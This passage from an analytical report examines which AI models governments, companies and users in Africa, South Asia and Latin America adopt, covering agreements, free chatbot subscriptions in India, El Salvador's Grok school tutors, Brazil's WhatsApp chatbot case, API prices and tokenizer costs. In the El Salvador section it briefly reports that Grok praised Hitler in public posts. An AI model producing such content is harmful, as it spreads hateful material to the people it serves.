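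*Vambo AI Releases MORENA, a 1.5B Open-Weight Model Trained From Scratch* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a newer and larger model, with 1.5 billion weights that anyone can download. MORENA beat larger models from Google, Meta and Alibaba on one language benchmark, according to *A homegrown African AI model is beating bigger rivals* (Udinmwen, 2026). A small team can evidently now build a useful model for a few neglected languages without starting from a foreign one. Such a model is unlikely to match the general knowledge and reasoning of one many times larger, which is the main reason to start from Qwen or Gemma.

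### What governments have signed

Rwanda has an agreement with Anthropic to bring AI into its government and schools, 华侨网 reports. The agreement is a memorandum of understanding, which states both sides' intentions but usually doesn't commit either to buy anything. It could still matter a great deal, because only about 7% of Rwandans use AI. If teachers and civil servants first use AI through Anthropic's Claude, the government will have chosen the default chatbot for many people who have never picked one themselves.

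South Africa signed a memorandum with China in August 2025 on AI research and on applications in education, agriculture and public services, according to China Media Project's timeline. *The United States, China, and AI Competition in Africa*, an article from February 2026, counts 52 African countries that had signed agreements with China by March 2025. Those agreements belong to a broader infrastructure programme that includes 5G networks, payment systems and surveillance technology, so the number does not mean that 52 governments use Chinese language models.

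Chinese cloud companies also sell directly to African firms. Africa Briefing's *DeepSeek takes cheap AI across Africa* reports that Harrison Li, a Huawei Cloud manager, presented DeepSeek's model at Qhala in Nairobi, in a package with Huawei's hosting and data services. This was a sales offer, and the article does not report how many customers accepted it. A customer who takes the package gets a low price but little of the independence that open weights can bring, because the model runs on Huawei's machines.

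Huawei has pledged more than $400 million for African data centres and 5G laboratories, and Alibaba's cloud business operates in South Africa, according to the Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation.

Some African governments already use Chinese systems that are not language models and do not affect which chatbot people use. Uganda launched a national facial recognition system from Huawei in 2020. In July 2026, China's weather agency supplied Djibouti with an upgraded early-warning system that produces three-day forecasts every six hours.

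| Government | Partner | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda | Anthropic | AI in government and schools | Memorandum |
| South Africa | Chinese government | Research, education, agriculture and public services | Memorandum |
| Uganda | Sunbird AI | Local-language model with a Qwen base | Released model |
| Uganda | Huawei | Facial recognition | System launched in 2020 |
| Djibouti | China's weather agency | Weather warnings | System delivered in 2026 |

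Google works with African universities on language technology and has released WAXAL, an open collection of African speech, according to The Star's *Africa emerges as new arena in US-China competition over artificial intelligence* (2026). This research cooperation does not commit any ministry to Gemini. Public announcements probably understate the American position in government offices, because an assistant that comes with the renewal of an office-software contract rarely makes the news.

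### Do African developers choose China?

Munga, who cites *New York Times* reporting from August 2026, argues that African developers are "choosing what China offers" and would choose differently if American companies offered something competitive. The argument suits her purpose, since she is trying to persuade Washington to compete for these developers, but the individual cases mostly support it. Sunbird added a Gemma version, and Curacel sends its most sensitive work to Western models, which developers who favoured China for its own sake would have little reason to do.

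The cases also show that price and control are separate motives that can lead to different decisions. Sunbird needed control because it continued a model's training on Ugandan radio transcripts and published the result. It could not have done this with a closed model, however cheap the API was, so its options were open-weight models such as Qwen, Gemma and Llama. Curacel's known reason is price. Whether it also gained control depends on where it runs GLM. If it pays for an API, it depends on a foreign supplier just as an OpenAI customer does.

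African researchers who favour Chinese open-weight models often stress control. Lawrence Nderu, a computer scientist at Kenya's Jomo Kenyatta University of Agriculture and Technology, told the state-owned newspaper China Daily (*Chinese AI gains ground in Africa*, 2026) that such models let African teams keep sensitive data on local machines and adapt the software to their own priorities. He wants to use them "as scaffolding to train our researchers" until African institutions own and run their systems, but he also warns of risks to data protection. Harun Katusya, a Kenyan data scientist, says in the same article that many institutions are going digital "without strong AI governance frameworks".

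Vota (2026), in *Borrow the Ceiling While Building Africa's Artificial Intelligence Floor*, likewise wants AI that workers can run on their own handsets and that nobody in Washington can turn off. An American open-weight model would meet that requirement as well as a Chinese one would. Users of either would still depend on imported chips and, in many cases, on a foreign cloud company, as allAfrica points out.

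DeepSeek's fame has influenced African developers less than some people expected. In *DeepSeek R1*, Quansah (March 2025) hoped that developers would adapt R1 to languages such as Swahili, Hausa and Amharic, and thought that African countries might turn to China for partnerships. None of the seven models in the table above is built on a DeepSeek model. R1 has 671 billion weights, about 21 times as many as the larger Sunflower model, so retraining it is far too expensive for most small teams. Alibaba and Google publish models in sizes that such teams can afford to retrain, and Sunbird has used models from both companies.

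## What have South Asian governments and firms chosen?

American companies offered free subscriptions to hundreds of millions of people in India, and American chatbots lead there by a wide margin. India's government has subsidised Indian developers who train their own models. Pakistan buys far more of its digital infrastructure from China than India does, but limited evidence suggests that Pakistanis also rely mainly on American models.

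### Free subscriptions in India

Perplexity, an American company that makes a search chatbot, started the giveaways in July 2025 through the mobile operator Bharti Airtel. All Airtel users could claim a year of its paid version, as Padmanabhan (2026), in *From ‘free for a year’ to card-on-file*, describes. Google followed in October through Jio, the country's largest operator, in whose parent company it had bought a stake in 2020. OpenAI did without an operator. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Giving Away Year of Free ChatGPT to Lure More India Users* (2025) reported that anyone in India who signed up from 4 November would get a free year of ChatGPT Go, the company's cheapest paid plan. (Bloomberg gave the normal price as 399 rupees a year, but it is 399 rupees a month, a little under $5.)

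| Plan | Offered through | Free period | Normal price | First free periods end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Pro | Airtel | 12 months | ₹17,000 a year | July 2026 |
| ChatGPT Go | OpenAI | 12 months | ₹399 a month | November 2026 |
| Google AI Pro | Jio | 18 months | ₹35,100 for 18 months | April 2027 |

Google's offer was the most generous, worth ₹1,950 a month. According to *Jio Discontinues Free Google AI Pro Subscription for New Users* (Chouhan, 2026), customers keep the subscription only while they stay on an unlimited 5G plan that costs at least ₹349. This gives them a reason not to leave Jio or move to a cheaper plan. A month of ChatGPT Go costs more than that 5G recharge, which shows how expensive a chatbot subscription is by Indian standards.

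Perplexity needed a telecom operator more than its rivals did. Nikhil Pahwa, founder of the digital policy publication MediaNama, writes on Scroll.in that it was less famous than ChatGPT or Gemini and had nothing like WhatsApp to distribute it. A large user base in India would also help it raise money. He also recalls an earlier giveaway, Facebook's Free Basics, which gave people free data for a few chosen websites, whereas the AI offers gave them a free subscription. India's telecom regulator stopped Free Basics in 2016 by forbidding operators to charge different prices for different content.

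### What happened when the offers ended

In January 2026, before the first free year was over, Perplexity began to require a payment card from its users, including Airtel customers who had understood that they would get a full year for nothing. *Airtel Discontinues Free Perplexity Pro Offer Worth Rs 17,000* (Rahul M, 2026) reports that Airtel then closed the offer to new claimants and replaced it with a year of Adobe Express, a design program. Jio did much the same in November. *ജിയോ റീചാർജിൽ വൻ മാറ്റം* (2026), from the Malayalam-language newspaper Mathrubhumi, names the replacement as Canva, another design program. Both operators seem to have treated the chatbot as a perk they could swap for another.

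People who had already claimed Google's plan keep it free for their full 18 months, so the last of them will not have to pay until about May 2028. Nobody knows yet how many will pay to keep it.

The first free years of ChatGPT Go in India ended on 4 November 2026, and the plan renews at ₹399 a month unless the user cancels, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026). Some users who try to cancel get an offer of ₹99 a month for three months. *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the offer may appear after they tell OpenAI that the price is too high and that they are choosing Gemini instead. In August, OpenAI also announced that it would show advertisements below ChatGPT's answers to adults in India on the free and Go plans, according to Prokerala's *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers*.

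Anyone who cancels Go can keep using the free version of ChatGPT, so the end of the offer is a bigger risk to OpenAI's subscription income than to ChatGPT's place as the chatbot Indians open first.

### How many Indians use each chatbot

The most detailed public figures are estimates from the app-data company Sensor Tower. The Week's *ChatGPT vs Perplexity AI vs Google Gemini* (2025) gives the daily figures, and PoweredbyAI's *India’s AI boom pushes firms to trade near-term revenue for users* gives the monthly ones.

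| Chatbot | Daily users, 8 December 2025 | Monthly users, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 73 million | 180 million |
| Gemini | 17 million | 118 million |
| Perplexity | no figure | 19 million |
| Meta AI | no figure | 12 million |

OpenAI (2026) announced in February that ChatGPT had more than 100 million weekly users in India. This is consistent with Sensor Tower's data, since a weekly count should fall between a daily and a monthly one. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* reports that India has more than twice as many ChatGPT users as the United States. But Indians used chatbot apps less intensively in 2025, when Americans spent about 21% more time on them each week.

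Gemini looks much closer to ChatGPT in monthly users than in daily users. About 41% of ChatGPT's monthly users opened it on a given day, compared with 14% of Gemini's. The daily and monthly counts are a month apart, so these percentages are rough, but a gap that wide probably means many people tried Gemini, or had it on their phone, without making a habit of it. The figure for Meta almost certainly understates how many people use its model, because it appears to count the separate Meta AI app and not the assistant inside WhatsApp.

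The free offers clearly brought in users. *India's app downloads rebounded to 25.5 billion in 2025* (BusinessGhana) reports that downloads of generative AI apps in India tripled in a year, from 198 million to 602 million, and attributes this partly to free premium plans and new image generators. But a free plan from a phone company was not enough to make a chatbot the default. Airtel's 360 million customers could get Perplexity free, yet at most about 5% of them were using it in January, when it had 19 million monthly users. ChatGPT had more than nine times as many users without a phone company's backing.

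The four most downloaded AI apps of 2025 were ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok, all American. Sensor Tower found that downloads in the first quarter of 2026 were 69% higher than a year earlier, and that ChatGPT had passed 300 million total downloads in India.

### The IndiaAI Mission and Indian models

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a budget of about ₹104 billion, then worth $1.25 billion. Its largest component is computing. Private data-centre companies bid to supply most of the chips, and the government pays part of the rent for the start-ups, universities and researchers it approves. By late 2025 the scheme offered about 38,000 chips at an average of ₹65 an hour, less than a dollar and well below normal commercial rates.

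The mission also pays teams to build Indian models. It picked Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru start-up, in April 2025 and had selected twelve teams by September. They include BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, as well as the established companies Tech Mahindra and Fractal.

"Indian model" can mean a model that an Indian team trained from scratch or one it adapted from a foreign base model, and Sarvam has made both kinds.

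| Model | Maker | Released | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krutrim-2 | Krutrim | February 2025 | Mistral NeMo (France) |
| Sarvam-M | Sarvam AI | May 2025 | Mistral Small (France) |
| Fathom-R1 | Fractal | May 2025 | A Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained further (China) |
| Sarvam-Translate | Sarvam AI | June 2025 | Gemma 3 (Google) |
| Zia | Zoho | July 2025 | None |
| Sarvam 30B and 105B | Sarvam AI | February 2026 | None |
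| Param2 | BharatGen | February 2026 | None |

Sarvam-M drew criticism in India because its developer, the company chosen to build a national model, had started from a French one. Nine months later, Sarvam presented two models it had trained from scratch on the mission's chips. The larger has 105 billion weights, about 70 times as many as South Africa's MORENA. Cheap computing explains much of that difference. A team that must rent chips at the market price has a strong reason to start from Qwen or Gemma, as Sunbird did in Uganda.

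There is much less evidence that people use these models. The agency that runs Aadhaar, India's identity system, agreed in March 2025 to run Sarvam's technology on its own servers for spoken conversations with residents. The contract could bring an Indian model to a very large number of people who did not choose it. No Indian app was among the top four chatbots that people pick for themselves.

### What Indian companies and offices run

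Large Indian companies have mostly announced partnerships with American developers. Tata Group, the country's biggest conglomerate, has an agreement with OpenAI that covers AI infrastructure in India and business adoption of AI. Infosys, a large IT services company, announced a partnership with Anthropic the same month. These deals also matter to other companies, because Indian IT firms build and run software for banks and manufacturers around the world. But the announcements don't show how much of the firms' work runs on GPT or Claude.

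OpenAI describes its work with Tata as building "sovereign AI capabilities". A data centre in India can keep Indian data in the country and under Indian law, but the model running there would still be closed and under OpenAI's control.

In 2025 India's central government moved the email accounts of about 1.2 million employees to Zoho, an Indian software company, and the education ministry told its officials to use Zoho's office programs. Zoho has also trained its own language models, called Zia. The contract was for email, not AI, but if Zoho bundles an assistant with that software, the deal may give more civil servants access to an Indian model than the IndiaAI Mission does.

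### How India has treated Chinese models

India has restricted Chinese apps more than almost any other country has. After Indian and Chinese soldiers died in a border clash in June 2020, India banned TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps, and it banned hundreds more in the following years. It did not ban DeepSeek, though a ban would have fitted that pattern.

The first official reactions were more mixed. On 29 January 2025, nine days after DeepSeek released R1, India's finance ministry advised its staff not to use AI tools, including ChatGPT and DeepSeek, on office devices because they could expose confidential documents. The next day Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for information technology, said India would soon host DeepSeek's model on Indian servers.

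The two positions are compatible. The finance ministry was worried about where documents go when officials paste them into a foreign company's chatbot, which applies equally to American companies. Vaishnaw was talking about downloaded model weights, and if an Indian data centre runs those, users' questions stay in India. The Indian company Krutrim took this approach within days by hosting DeepSeek's models on its own cloud service.

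Fractal went further and built Fathom-R1 on Chinese weights. A few months later the government selected the company for the IndiaAI Mission, so using a Chinese base evidently did not disqualify it. It is unclear from one firm how common this is.

The finance ministry's advice was an instruction to its own staff, not a national ban. It is unclear how strictly Indian authorities treat Chinese models in late 2026. They could easily enforce a rule against the DeepSeek app through the app stores, but a rule against the model weights would be very hard to enforce because a company can run them inside its product without telling anyone.

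### Pakistan, Bangladesh, Sri Lanka and Nepal

China is Pakistan's closest partner in technology. China Mobile owns Zong, one of the country's main mobile operators. Huawei supplied the camera network that police use in Lahore and has pledged to train Pakistanis in AI. As with Huawei's system in Uganda, none of this determines which chatbot people use, because a student in Lahore can open ChatGPT over a Chinese-owned phone network as easily as over any other.

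Wang and Siler-Evans found that Chinese chatbots gained little use in most of South Asia, even after R1. In October 2025, OpenAI brought ChatGPT Go to Pakistan, Bangladesh, Sri Lanka and Nepal as a paid plan rather than free for a year. The larger obstacle in Pakistan is internet access, since Misra and colleagues' estimates imply that fewer than a third of working-age Pakistanis were online.

Developers in these countries have also tended to start from American models, at least in the best-known projects. Meta's Llama is the base for Alif, an Urdu model, TituLLM, a Bengali model from the Bangladeshi company Hishab, and SinLlama, a Sinhala model from researchers in Sri Lanka. Researchers have also trained Llama further on Nepali text. These projects date from 2024 and 2025, when Llama was still a common choice, and developers who start now may well prefer Qwen, as most do worldwide. There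 is almost no evidence for Nepal and Sri Lanka beyond such research projects.

### Alignment, price and distribution

Political alignment does not seem to be the main reason people in South Asia use the models they do. Chinese chatbots have gained little ground in most of the region, and Urdu developers have built on an American model, while a company in India's own national programme has built on a Chinese one. If alignment decided the matter, Pakistanis would favour DeepSeek and Indian developers would avoid Chinese weights. This evidence is limited to two countries and a handful of models.

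Price alone does not explain the pattern either, since DeepSeek's chatbot is free in both Pakistan and India. American companies had the advantage of arriving first with products people already knew, and in India they also offered free premium plans and reached customers through the two biggest phone operators. Perplexity's weak result with Airtel suggests that being well known mattered more than the operator's help.

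Alignment probably matters more when a government is the buyer. India's choice of Zoho for official email and its subsidies for Sarvam and BharatGen are political decisions to depend less on foreign suppliers, American ones included. A Pakistani ministry that already runs on Huawei equipment could easily choose a Chinese model in its next contract, but that need not change what Pakistanis use on their own phones.

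## What have Latin American governments and firms chosen?

In Latin America, a president, a messaging company and a bank's head office have each chosen AI models for people who had little say. Nearly all of those models are American. Brazilian developers who wanted open weights to adapt are the main group to have chosen Chinese models. The best-known regional model, Latam-GPT, is an adapted version of Meta's Llama.

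### Grok in El Salvador's schools

On 11 December 2025, President Nayib Bukele and Elon Musk's company xAI announced that xAI's chatbot Grok would tutor students in El Salvador's public schools. xAI (2025) promised to reach more than 5,000 schools and over a million students within two years, with lessons that follow the national curriculum and adjust to each student's pace.

The two sides have published little about the terms. *Bukele anticipa “noticias fantásticas” sobre Grok en escuelas* (Martínez, 2026) reports that Jen Kha, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, said in an interview that El Salvador had put Grok in its schools for free. Her firm has invested in xAI, so she may well know the price, but she also has a reason to promote the deal. In return, xAI expects to develop the system jointly with the government and to produce new datasets and teaching methods that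 it can use elsewhere, and Bukele described his country as "a testbed for innovation".

The school reform is older than the agreement with xAI. According to *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (Estrategia & Negocios, 2026), it began with ten schools in 2024 and now aims to reach about 500,000 students, half the number xAI announced. *Nayib Bukele asegura que escuelas con tutores de IA alcanzaron el nivel* (Minero, 2026) reports that a pilot in 171 schools ran for just over a year and that the programme had spread to more than 1,000 schools by September 2026. Bukele then promised to cover every public school within 18 months, by March 2028, which is three months later than xAI's original target.

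In June 2026, pupils from the pilot schools took PISA for Schools, a test whose results can be compared with those of the international PISA survey of 15-year-olds. Bukele announced that their scores in reading, mathematics and science were close to the 2022 averages for Germany and Sweden.

Little of the credit for the results belongs to Grok. The pilot must have started months before the deal with xAI, and El Salvador in English's *How El Salvador Is Using AI Tutors to Transform Public Education* (2026) names two other companies, Kira Learning and I Hate Flying Bugs, as the AI tools' developers. The schools also received teacher training, new materials and better internet connections, and Bukele has said that the tutors do not explain all of the results. Only 1,198 students took part, about seven per school. According to Minero, the World Bank warned that the scores describe only those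 schools, not the whole country. Without a comparison with similar schools outside the programme, it is hard to say how much any part of the reform helped.

In March 2026, the World Bank approved a $501 million loan for schooling in El Salvador, to be spent by 2031 (World Bank, 2026). The bank pays out the loan as the education ministry meets targets, some of which concern the effective use of technology. This gives the ministry a reason to keep an AI platform running in classrooms for years, though not necessarily Grok, which the bank's announcement does not mention.

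Salvadoran critics have mostly attacked the government's priorities. *DESPIDIERON A MILES DE MAESTROS EXPERIMENTADOS, AHORA EL MINED BUSCA A TUTORES* (Diario Co Latino, 2026) accuses the ministry of dismissing thousands of experienced teachers and then advertising for tutors, including foreign ones. A column in the same newspaper, *Economía e IA* (2026), calls Bukele out of touch for announcing AI tutors during an economic crisis. Jouli (2026), in *El Salvador*, objects that public education now follows rules set by a financial and technological aristocracy. Grok's record is another concern. In July 2025 it praised Hitler in public posts on X, Musk's social network, and xAI apologised.

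A Salvadoran pupil whose school adopts Grok may use it from second grade onwards, and can't ignore it the way Indian adults could ignore the free subscriptions that phone companies gave them. Although El Salvador's government very publicly chose one American company's chatbot, it also depends on a second American company, Google. Global Voices' *AI hype narrative reaches the public healthcare system in El Salvador* (2026) describes the agreement that the government signed with Google in 2023 to modernise public services.

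### Meta AI and its rivals on WhatsApp

WhatsApp has about 150 million users in Brazil, a country of just over 210 million people. In October 2024, its owner, Meta, added an assistant called Meta AI, which users open by tapping a blue circle in the app. Luzia, a chatbot from Spain, and Zapia, one from Colombia, were already available as contacts that people could message. They connected through WhatsApp's business API, which airlines and shops also use to answer customers.

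A year later, Meta changed the rules for that API. *Opinion of the Reporting Commissioner* (Gomes, 2026) reproduces the new terms, which ban AI companies from using the API if a chatbot is the main thing they offer. A shop may still have a chatbot that answers questions about deliveries. Meta decides at its "sole discretion" whether a chatbot is a service's main offering. PPC Land's *Brazil blocks Meta's WhatsApp AI chatbot ban in surprise move* reports that the ban was to take full effect on 15 January 2026 and also covered ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Perplexity, but not Meta AI.

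The chatbot companies Luzia and Zapia complained to Brazil's competition authority, CADE, in November 2025. They argued that Meta had encouraged AI companies to build on WhatsApp, launched a competing product and then shut them out. Meta replied that chatbots were straining its systems. Meta also earned nothing from the chatbots, because it lets businesses answer customers for free, expecting them to pay for other messages, such as advertisements. Users could still reach the chatbots through the chatbot companies' own apps.

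Gomes, the CADE commissioner who handled Meta's appeal, points out a practical problem with that last argument. Brazilian mobile operators often exempt WhatsApp from customers' data allowances, so asking a chatbot a question inside WhatsApp is free, while downloading and using a separate app uses up data. This kind of pricing, which India banned when it stopped Free Basics, gives Brazilians with little data a reason to use whichever assistant Meta allows into WhatsApp.

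On 12 January 2026, three days before the deadline, CADE (2026) opened an inquiry and suspended the new terms, with a fine of 250,000 reais for each day of non-compliance. It rarely intervenes this early. Gomes's staff found 80 cases in which someone had asked for an interim measure like this, and CADE had granted one in 26 of them. Meta won a court order in January that froze the measure, but the judge reversed that order on 3 March, and CADE's tribunal then upheld the measure unanimously.

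Meta let the chatbots back in but began charging their providers for each message. In April the tribunal ruled that this also breached the measure, since a high enough price can keep competitors out as effectively as a ban. CADE required Meta to restore access on the old terms, without extra charges, and kept the daily fine in place until it complied. Meta argued that the order did not forbid charging and that its prices were reasonable.

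A full year of the fine would come to roughly $17 million, less than an hour of Meta's revenue. The interim measure does not settle whether Meta broke the law, and CADE's inquiry into that question appears to be still open. The EU also ordered Meta in June 2026 to give rival assistants free access to WhatsApp (Souza, 2026, *União Europeia impõe medida e dá a IAs rivais acesso livre*).

Brazil's government wants to give CADE more power over large technology companies. Folha de S.Paulo's *Governo Lula e relator querem aprovar regulação concorrencial das big techs* (2026) reported at the end of October that ministers and legislators hoped to pass a bill by December, before a more right-wing Congress takes office. The United States opposes the bill.

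The case is more about which company reaches Brazilians than about which country's models they use. Three of the five chatbots named above are American, and Luzia has run on models from OpenAI and Meta. But the same terms would exclude a Chinese chatbot, or a Brazilian one built on Qwen, from the app Brazilians use most.

It is less clear how far being built into WhatsApp makes Meta AI the default. Perplexity's offer through Airtel won few regular users in India. ChatGPT is very popular in Brazil even though OpenAI doesn't own a messaging app. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that Brazilians sent ChatGPT about 140 million messages a day. Meta AI's advantage is probably greatest among people who have never looked for a chatbot and those who run out of data before the end of the month.

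### Latam-GPT, and why language matters less here

Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) led the development of Latam-GPT with dozens of universities, libraries and public bodies across the region. President Gabriel Boric's government presented it in February 2026. CENIA started from the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and trained it further on Latin American material, mostly in Spanish and Portuguese. The partners had collected more than eight terabytes of text.

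Latam-GPT's budget was about $550,000, mainly from CENIA and CAF, a regional development bank. That is very little for a model of this size, and it was enough only because Meta had already paid for the original training. CENIA trained the first version on Amazon's cloud, so both the base model and the computing came from American companies. It planned to move later work to a new supercomputer at the University of Tarapacá in northern Chile.

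CENIA designed Latam-GPT as a base for developers to turn into products for schools, hospitals or companies, rather than as a rival to ChatGPT for the general public. There is little evidence of actual use. One early adopter, the Chilean company Digevo, planned to build airline and retail customer-service chatbots that would understand local slang. Developers who want an open-weight model in Spanish can also choose a recent version of Qwen or Gemma, while Latam-GPT is built on Llama 3.1, which was already a year and a half old when Latam-GPT came out.

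Latin American developers face much tougher competition from general models than Sunbird did in Uganda. Little text exists online in the languages Sunbird covers, but the web is full of Spanish and Portuguese. Spanish has around 500 million native speakers and Portuguese more than 200 million, which gives American and Chinese developers a commercial reason to support both, and all the leading models write them fluently. Language rules out most models for a Ugandan who wants answers in Acholi but almost none for a Brazilian, whose choice therefore depends on price, familiarity and distribution.

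Millions of people in the region speak Quechua, Guaraní or Nahuatl, which the major models handle much less well than Spanish, and CENIA has said it wants to add indigenous languages. The other argument for a regional model is that a model can write perfect Spanish and still lack information about Chilean labour law or Peruvian history, because Latin American sources make up a small part of its training text. Developers can fix some of this by giving an ordinary model the relevant documents along with the question, so missing knowledge is a weaker reason to build a separate model than a missing language.

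### What agencies and companies run

Brazil has the region's largest public programme. In July 2024 the government presented a national AI plan with planned spending of 23 billion reais (then about $4 billion) over four years, including about 14 billion for innovation in businesses. The plan also includes a large supercomputer and support for models trained on Brazilian data. The state government of Piauí, in the poor north-east, has backed its own Portuguese-language model, SoberanIA. These projects may reduce Brazil's dependence on foreign models, but they will still need imported chips, and an American chip rule of November 2026 names Brazil.

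Brazilian federal agencies adopted OpenAI's models rather than wait for Brazilian ones. In 2024 the attorney general's office began using them, through Microsoft's cloud, to sort lawsuits against the government and flag those that needed quick action. The federal audit court had already given its staff ChatTCU, an assistant that also used GPT through Microsoft. Both agencies got the models as part of a cloud service they bought from Microsoft.

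| Organisation | Where | Use | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney general's office | Brazil | Sorting lawsuits | OpenAI's models |
| Federal audit court | Brazil | Staff assistant | GPT (OpenAI) |
| Mercado Libre | Founded in Argentina | Platform for its software developers | GPT (OpenAI) |
| BBVA | Mexico and other countries | Staff assistant | ChatGPT (OpenAI) |
| Amadeus AI | Brazil | Portuguese model, Amadeus-Verbo | Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) |
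| Amadeus AI and partners | Brazil | Portuguese model, GAIA | Gemma 3 (Google) |
| CENIA | Chile | Latam-GPT | Llama 3.1 (Meta) |

BBVA, a Spanish bank that owns the largest bank in Mexico, agreed in December 2025 to give ChatGPT to all of its roughly 120,000 employees. That decision, made in Spain, gave tens of thousands of Mexicans an American assistant at work. Few of the known cases involve European models, even when the buyer is European.

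Like Sunbird, the Brazilian start-up Amadeus AI has used both Chinese and American base models. It adapted Qwen to Portuguese and helped the Federal University of Goiás and Google adapt Gemma. The table probably understates the use of Chinese models, because American suppliers publicise their large customers, while a firm that downloads Qwen has no reason to announce it.

Some officials started using AI before any agency had bought it. In January 2023, Juan Manuel Padilla, a judge in the Colombian city of Cartagena, quoted ChatGPT's answers in a ruling on whether an insurer had to cover an autistic child's treatment. Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed the case the following year, accepted that judges may use such tools in a supporting role, and called for guidelines. By then, court staff had had more than a year to get used to ChatGPT, which they already knew from home.

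### Cuba and Venezuela

OpenAI and Anthropic have long left Cuba and Venezuela off their lists of supported countries, and US sanctions make it harder to pay for American services there. DeepSeek is free and open to users in both countries, which helps explain why it has about half of Cuba's small market. Some Cubans and Venezuelans still reach American chatbots through virtual private networks, which hide their location. Traffic counts attribute those visits to other countries, so they may overstate DeepSeek's lead in Cuba.

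## How much does cost decide the choice?

Cost matters most to developers whose products send a model millions of requests, and very little to people who use a free chatbot. The advertised price is a poor guide to what developers will pay, because the same answer takes more tokens in some languages than in others. Some American models also now cost less than Chinese ones.

### What an adopter pays for

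A company that uses a model through an API pays for the tokens it sends and, at a higher rate, for the tokens the model produces. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the company pays the higher rate for that text too. DeepSeek's models do this unless the developer turns it off, so a one-line answer can cost as much as a page-long answer without reasoning.

A company that runs an open-weight model itself pays for specialised chips, electricity and engineers. One user told Fortune in July 2026 that the hardware for hosting a model in-house cost about $30,000. The hardware cost is much the same whether the machine answers ten questions a day or ten thousand. The largest models need far more hardware. Moonshot recommends running its Kimi K3 model, which has 2.8 trillion weights, on at least 64 chips, according to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm.

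Some services aren't available through every API. OpenAI has closed its fine-tuning service to new customers, so those who want to retrain a model on their own text have to use another supplier or start from open weights.

### Prices in late 2026

These are the standard prices that developers listed between September and December 2026, in dollars per million tokens. A million tokens is about 750,000 words of English.

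| Model | Developer | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | $8 | $40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | $8 | $40 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | $4 | $20 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | $2 | $10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | $1 | $5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | $0.66 to $1.32 | $1.98 to $3.96 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek | $0.22 to $0.44 | $0.66 to $1.32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Google | $0.25 | $1.50 |
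| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | $0.10 | $0.50 |

DeepSeek charges double at peak times. According to its *Models & Pricing*, weekday peak hours include 09:00 to 13:00 in Nairobi and 11:30 to 15:30 in India, so a Kenyan firm pays double for most of the morning. In São Paulo, the peak hours fall at night and in the early morning, so a Brazilian firm pays the lower rate for nearly all of its working day.

Wang and Siler-Evans reported in January 2026 that Chinese models cost between one-sixth and one-fourth as much as American ones. In late 2026, the ratio varies by model. Output from DeepSeek's V4 Pro costs between a twentieth and a tenth as much as output from the most expensive American models, but between a fifth and two fifths as much as output from GPT-6.2 Sol. Among the cheapest models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna costs less than DeepSeek's V4 Flash. These models differ in ability, so a buyer still has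 to test whether the cheaper one can do the job.

The prices also change quickly. In July 2026, Fortune compared $50 per million output tokens for Anthropic's Fable with $0.87 for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, a ratio of 57 to 1. Since then, DeepSeek has more than doubled even its off-peak price, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* announced a cut to $40. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists Gemini 4 Argon at an introductory price of $2 and $10 until 30 November, and twice that from the next day.

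Not all Chinese models are cheap, either. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes Kimi K3 as much cheaper to run than the leading American models. That is true of the most expensive American models, but Fortune reported in July that K3 cost $15 per million output tokens, more than GPT-6.2 Sol costs now.

European models were already priced close to Chinese ones in 2025. Mistral launched Medium 3 that May at $0.40 per million input tokens and $2 per million output tokens.

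Anyone may host an open-weight model, so its developer can't fully control the price. Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* lists V4 Flash at $0.09 for input and $0.18 for output, well under half of what DeepSeek charges. A customer can therefore use a Chinese model without paying a Chinese company.

### Why the same sentence costs more in some languages

Before training a model, its developer builds a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. The usual method starts from single bytes, the units in which computers store text. It finds the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a large sample of text, joins them into a new token, and repeats this many thousands of times. Most of the sample is usually in English or another widely used language, so common English words end up as single tokens, while a Swahili or Yoruba word may remain in several pieces.

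The writing system can make this worse. A plain English letter takes one byte, but a character in the scripts used for Amharic, Hindi or Tamil takes three. A tokenizer trained on little text in one of these scripts may split a single character into two or three tokens. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues, 2023) found that the same text could take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another.

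Developers can reduce the gap in token counts between languages by giving the tokenizer a larger vocabulary and training it on a more varied sample of text. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, it published token counts for one short greeting in 20 languages.

| Language | Older OpenAI tokenizer | GPT-4o's tokenizer | GPT-4o tokens relative to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 27 | 24 | 1.0 |
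| Hindi | 90 | 31 | 1.3 |
| Urdu | 82 | 33 | 1.4 |
| Gujarati | 145 | 33 | 1.4 |
| Tamil | 116 | 35 | 1.5 |
| Telugu | 159 | 45 | 1.9 |

At the same price per token, the greeting in Gujarati would have cost more than four times as much with the older tokenizer. Large South Asian languages probably gained more from the newer one than smaller African languages, which have much less text online. OpenAI's list included no language from sub-Saharan Africa. One greeting is a tiny sample, and each model family has its own tokenizer, so a buyer needs to run its own text through each model it is considering to compare costs.

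Tokens per word is also a slightly unfair measure for some languages. "I love you" is three words in English and one in Swahili, *ninakupenda*. Comparing whole sentences avoids the problem.

### A million questions a month

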